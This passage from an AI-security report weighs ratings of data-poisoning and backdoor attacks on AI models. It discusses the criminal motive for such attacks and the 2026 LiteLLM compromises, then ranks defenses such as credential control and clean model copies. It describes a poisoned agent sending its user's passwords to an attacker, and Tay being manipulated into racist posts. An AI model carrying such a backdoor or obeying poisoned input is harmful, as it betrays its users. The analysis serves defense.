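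(2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 2.4

This rounds to 2, or medium. The attack gets the easiest score for access, because members of the public can carry it out, and for resources, because it needs little money or equipment. Backdoor poisoning gets the same five scores. The groups rate the impact of both attacks as high.

These ratings make poisoning look more practical than the table above does, mainly because none of the five scores measures whether the attack will work. The groups' "reliability" criterion instead measures how much the attack damages the system's answers. The attack is open to the public in the sense that anyone can post a poisoned page, but the page may not get through a developer's filters or change the finished model.

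Averaging can also hide the most important obstacle. The groups score an attack on the database of documents that some AI systems consult before answering. It gets 3 for everything except access, where it gets 1 because the attacker needs a highly privileged internal account:

(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 2.6

This rounds to 3, so the attack counts as easier than poisoning public data. That is reasonable for someone who already has the account, but for everyone else, getting the account is most of the work, and high scores on the other four criteria don't make up for lacking it.

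The groups mark confidentiality as "not applicable" for both kinds of poisoning. That rating fits attacks meant to produce wrong answers, but Tramèr and colleagues, among others, have shown that poisoning can also expose private training data. A company that relied on these ratings might leave poisoning out of its privacy planning.

The assessment includes a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations. In 2016, Twitter users sent Tay racist messages, and it began posting similar ones. The users changed its behaviour quickly without breaking into anything, but the change was so obvious that Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours. Tay is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could make lasting, useful changes to a system.

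Campus Cyber and Hub France IA leave out generic attacks on computer systems, so their work can't be used to compare credential theft with poisoning. They also have yet to provide assessments of malicious code, corrupted weights, model substitution and theft from storage. They describe an attack on AI as a cyberattack plus an AI-specific attack, and conclude that companies must start with conventional security. This agrees with the comparison above for attacks from inside a company's systems, but their own rating of public data poisoning shows that it doesn't hold for every attack.

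### Do criminals have a reason to poison models?

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats to AI integrity. They argue that poisoning earns little compared with ransomware or stealing data or weights, and takes more skill than the payoff justifies. They acknowledge one possible exception, in which someone biases a model that investors rely on and trades ahead of its recommendations. But simpler financial crimes are available, and this attacker would struggle to predict how the model affected real trades, have to time the purchases correctly, and risk attracting regulators' attention.

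The incidents of 2026 mostly support them. After the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, someone checked which AI models the stolen accounts could run. The gateway intruders that Microsoft reported installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Criminals clearly value access to AI companies and their customers, and they can make money from it without changing the models. None of these thefts is evidence of poisoning or of an interest in it.

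The argument about skill is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne write about the most advanced models, whose developers have large security teams, but poisoning a smaller open-weight model can cost less than $50, as Mada and ProjectDiscovery showed. Banerjee and Aarne also expect AI tools to give terrorist groups more advanced hacking abilities, and criminals would presumably benefit too.

Criminals could also profit from poisoning more simply, by having an agent send them its user's passwords. Ordinary password-stealing malware does the same thing sooner. The malicious LiteLLM packages began collecting credentials as soon as people ran them, and the attackers didn't have to train a model, persuade people to adopt it and wait for a trigger.

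Banerjee and Aarne are therefore probably right about what most criminals will do for now, though the reason is less that poisoning can't be profitable than that theft is easier. Criminals' choices could change if package security improves, or if many more people run agents on models from unfamiliar publishers. The conclusion also offers little reassurance to a company that governments might target, since Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers.

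### What to protect first

Defenders should start with every account, token and public registry that can write to datasets, weights or the systems that release them. They should remove unneeded write access and make the remaining credentials expire. This protects against the techniques with the most evidence from real incidents and removes a step that many poisoning attacks depend on. Vectra AI argues that a security team has more influence over who can write to the data than over the poison itself.

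The packages and model files that come from outside the company are next. The company can already pin versions, wait a short time before installing new releases, and use model formats that hold no code, and none of these measures requires it to recognise a backdoor.

The company should also store clean copies of its models and their hashes where an intruder can't change them. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA rate going back to a stable version as simple and highly effective, while they rate removing a backdoor from a model as complex and give it their lowest score for effectiveness. Storing clean copies is cheap, and after an intrusion it may save the company from having to try to remove a backdoor.

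Record-keeping for training data should also start early, even if nobody has time to study the records yet. Scanning models for backdoors can come later, since a clean result does not replace control over who can change the model.

Most companies can leave defenses against memory faults until last, except for switching on error correction where the hardware supports it. Cloud providers that let customers share graphics processors have more reason to act. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA list a recommendation from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, to reserve graphics processors for the AI system, which would keep other customers' programs off them.

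Some companies need to add defenses in a different order. A developer that trains on public web pages should check that data from the start, because securing its own accounts won't stop someone else from changing a page. If its models are valuable enough for a government to target, it should require two people to approve changes to weights and training data as soon as it has secured its credentials, because an employee recruited by that government would already have a valid account.
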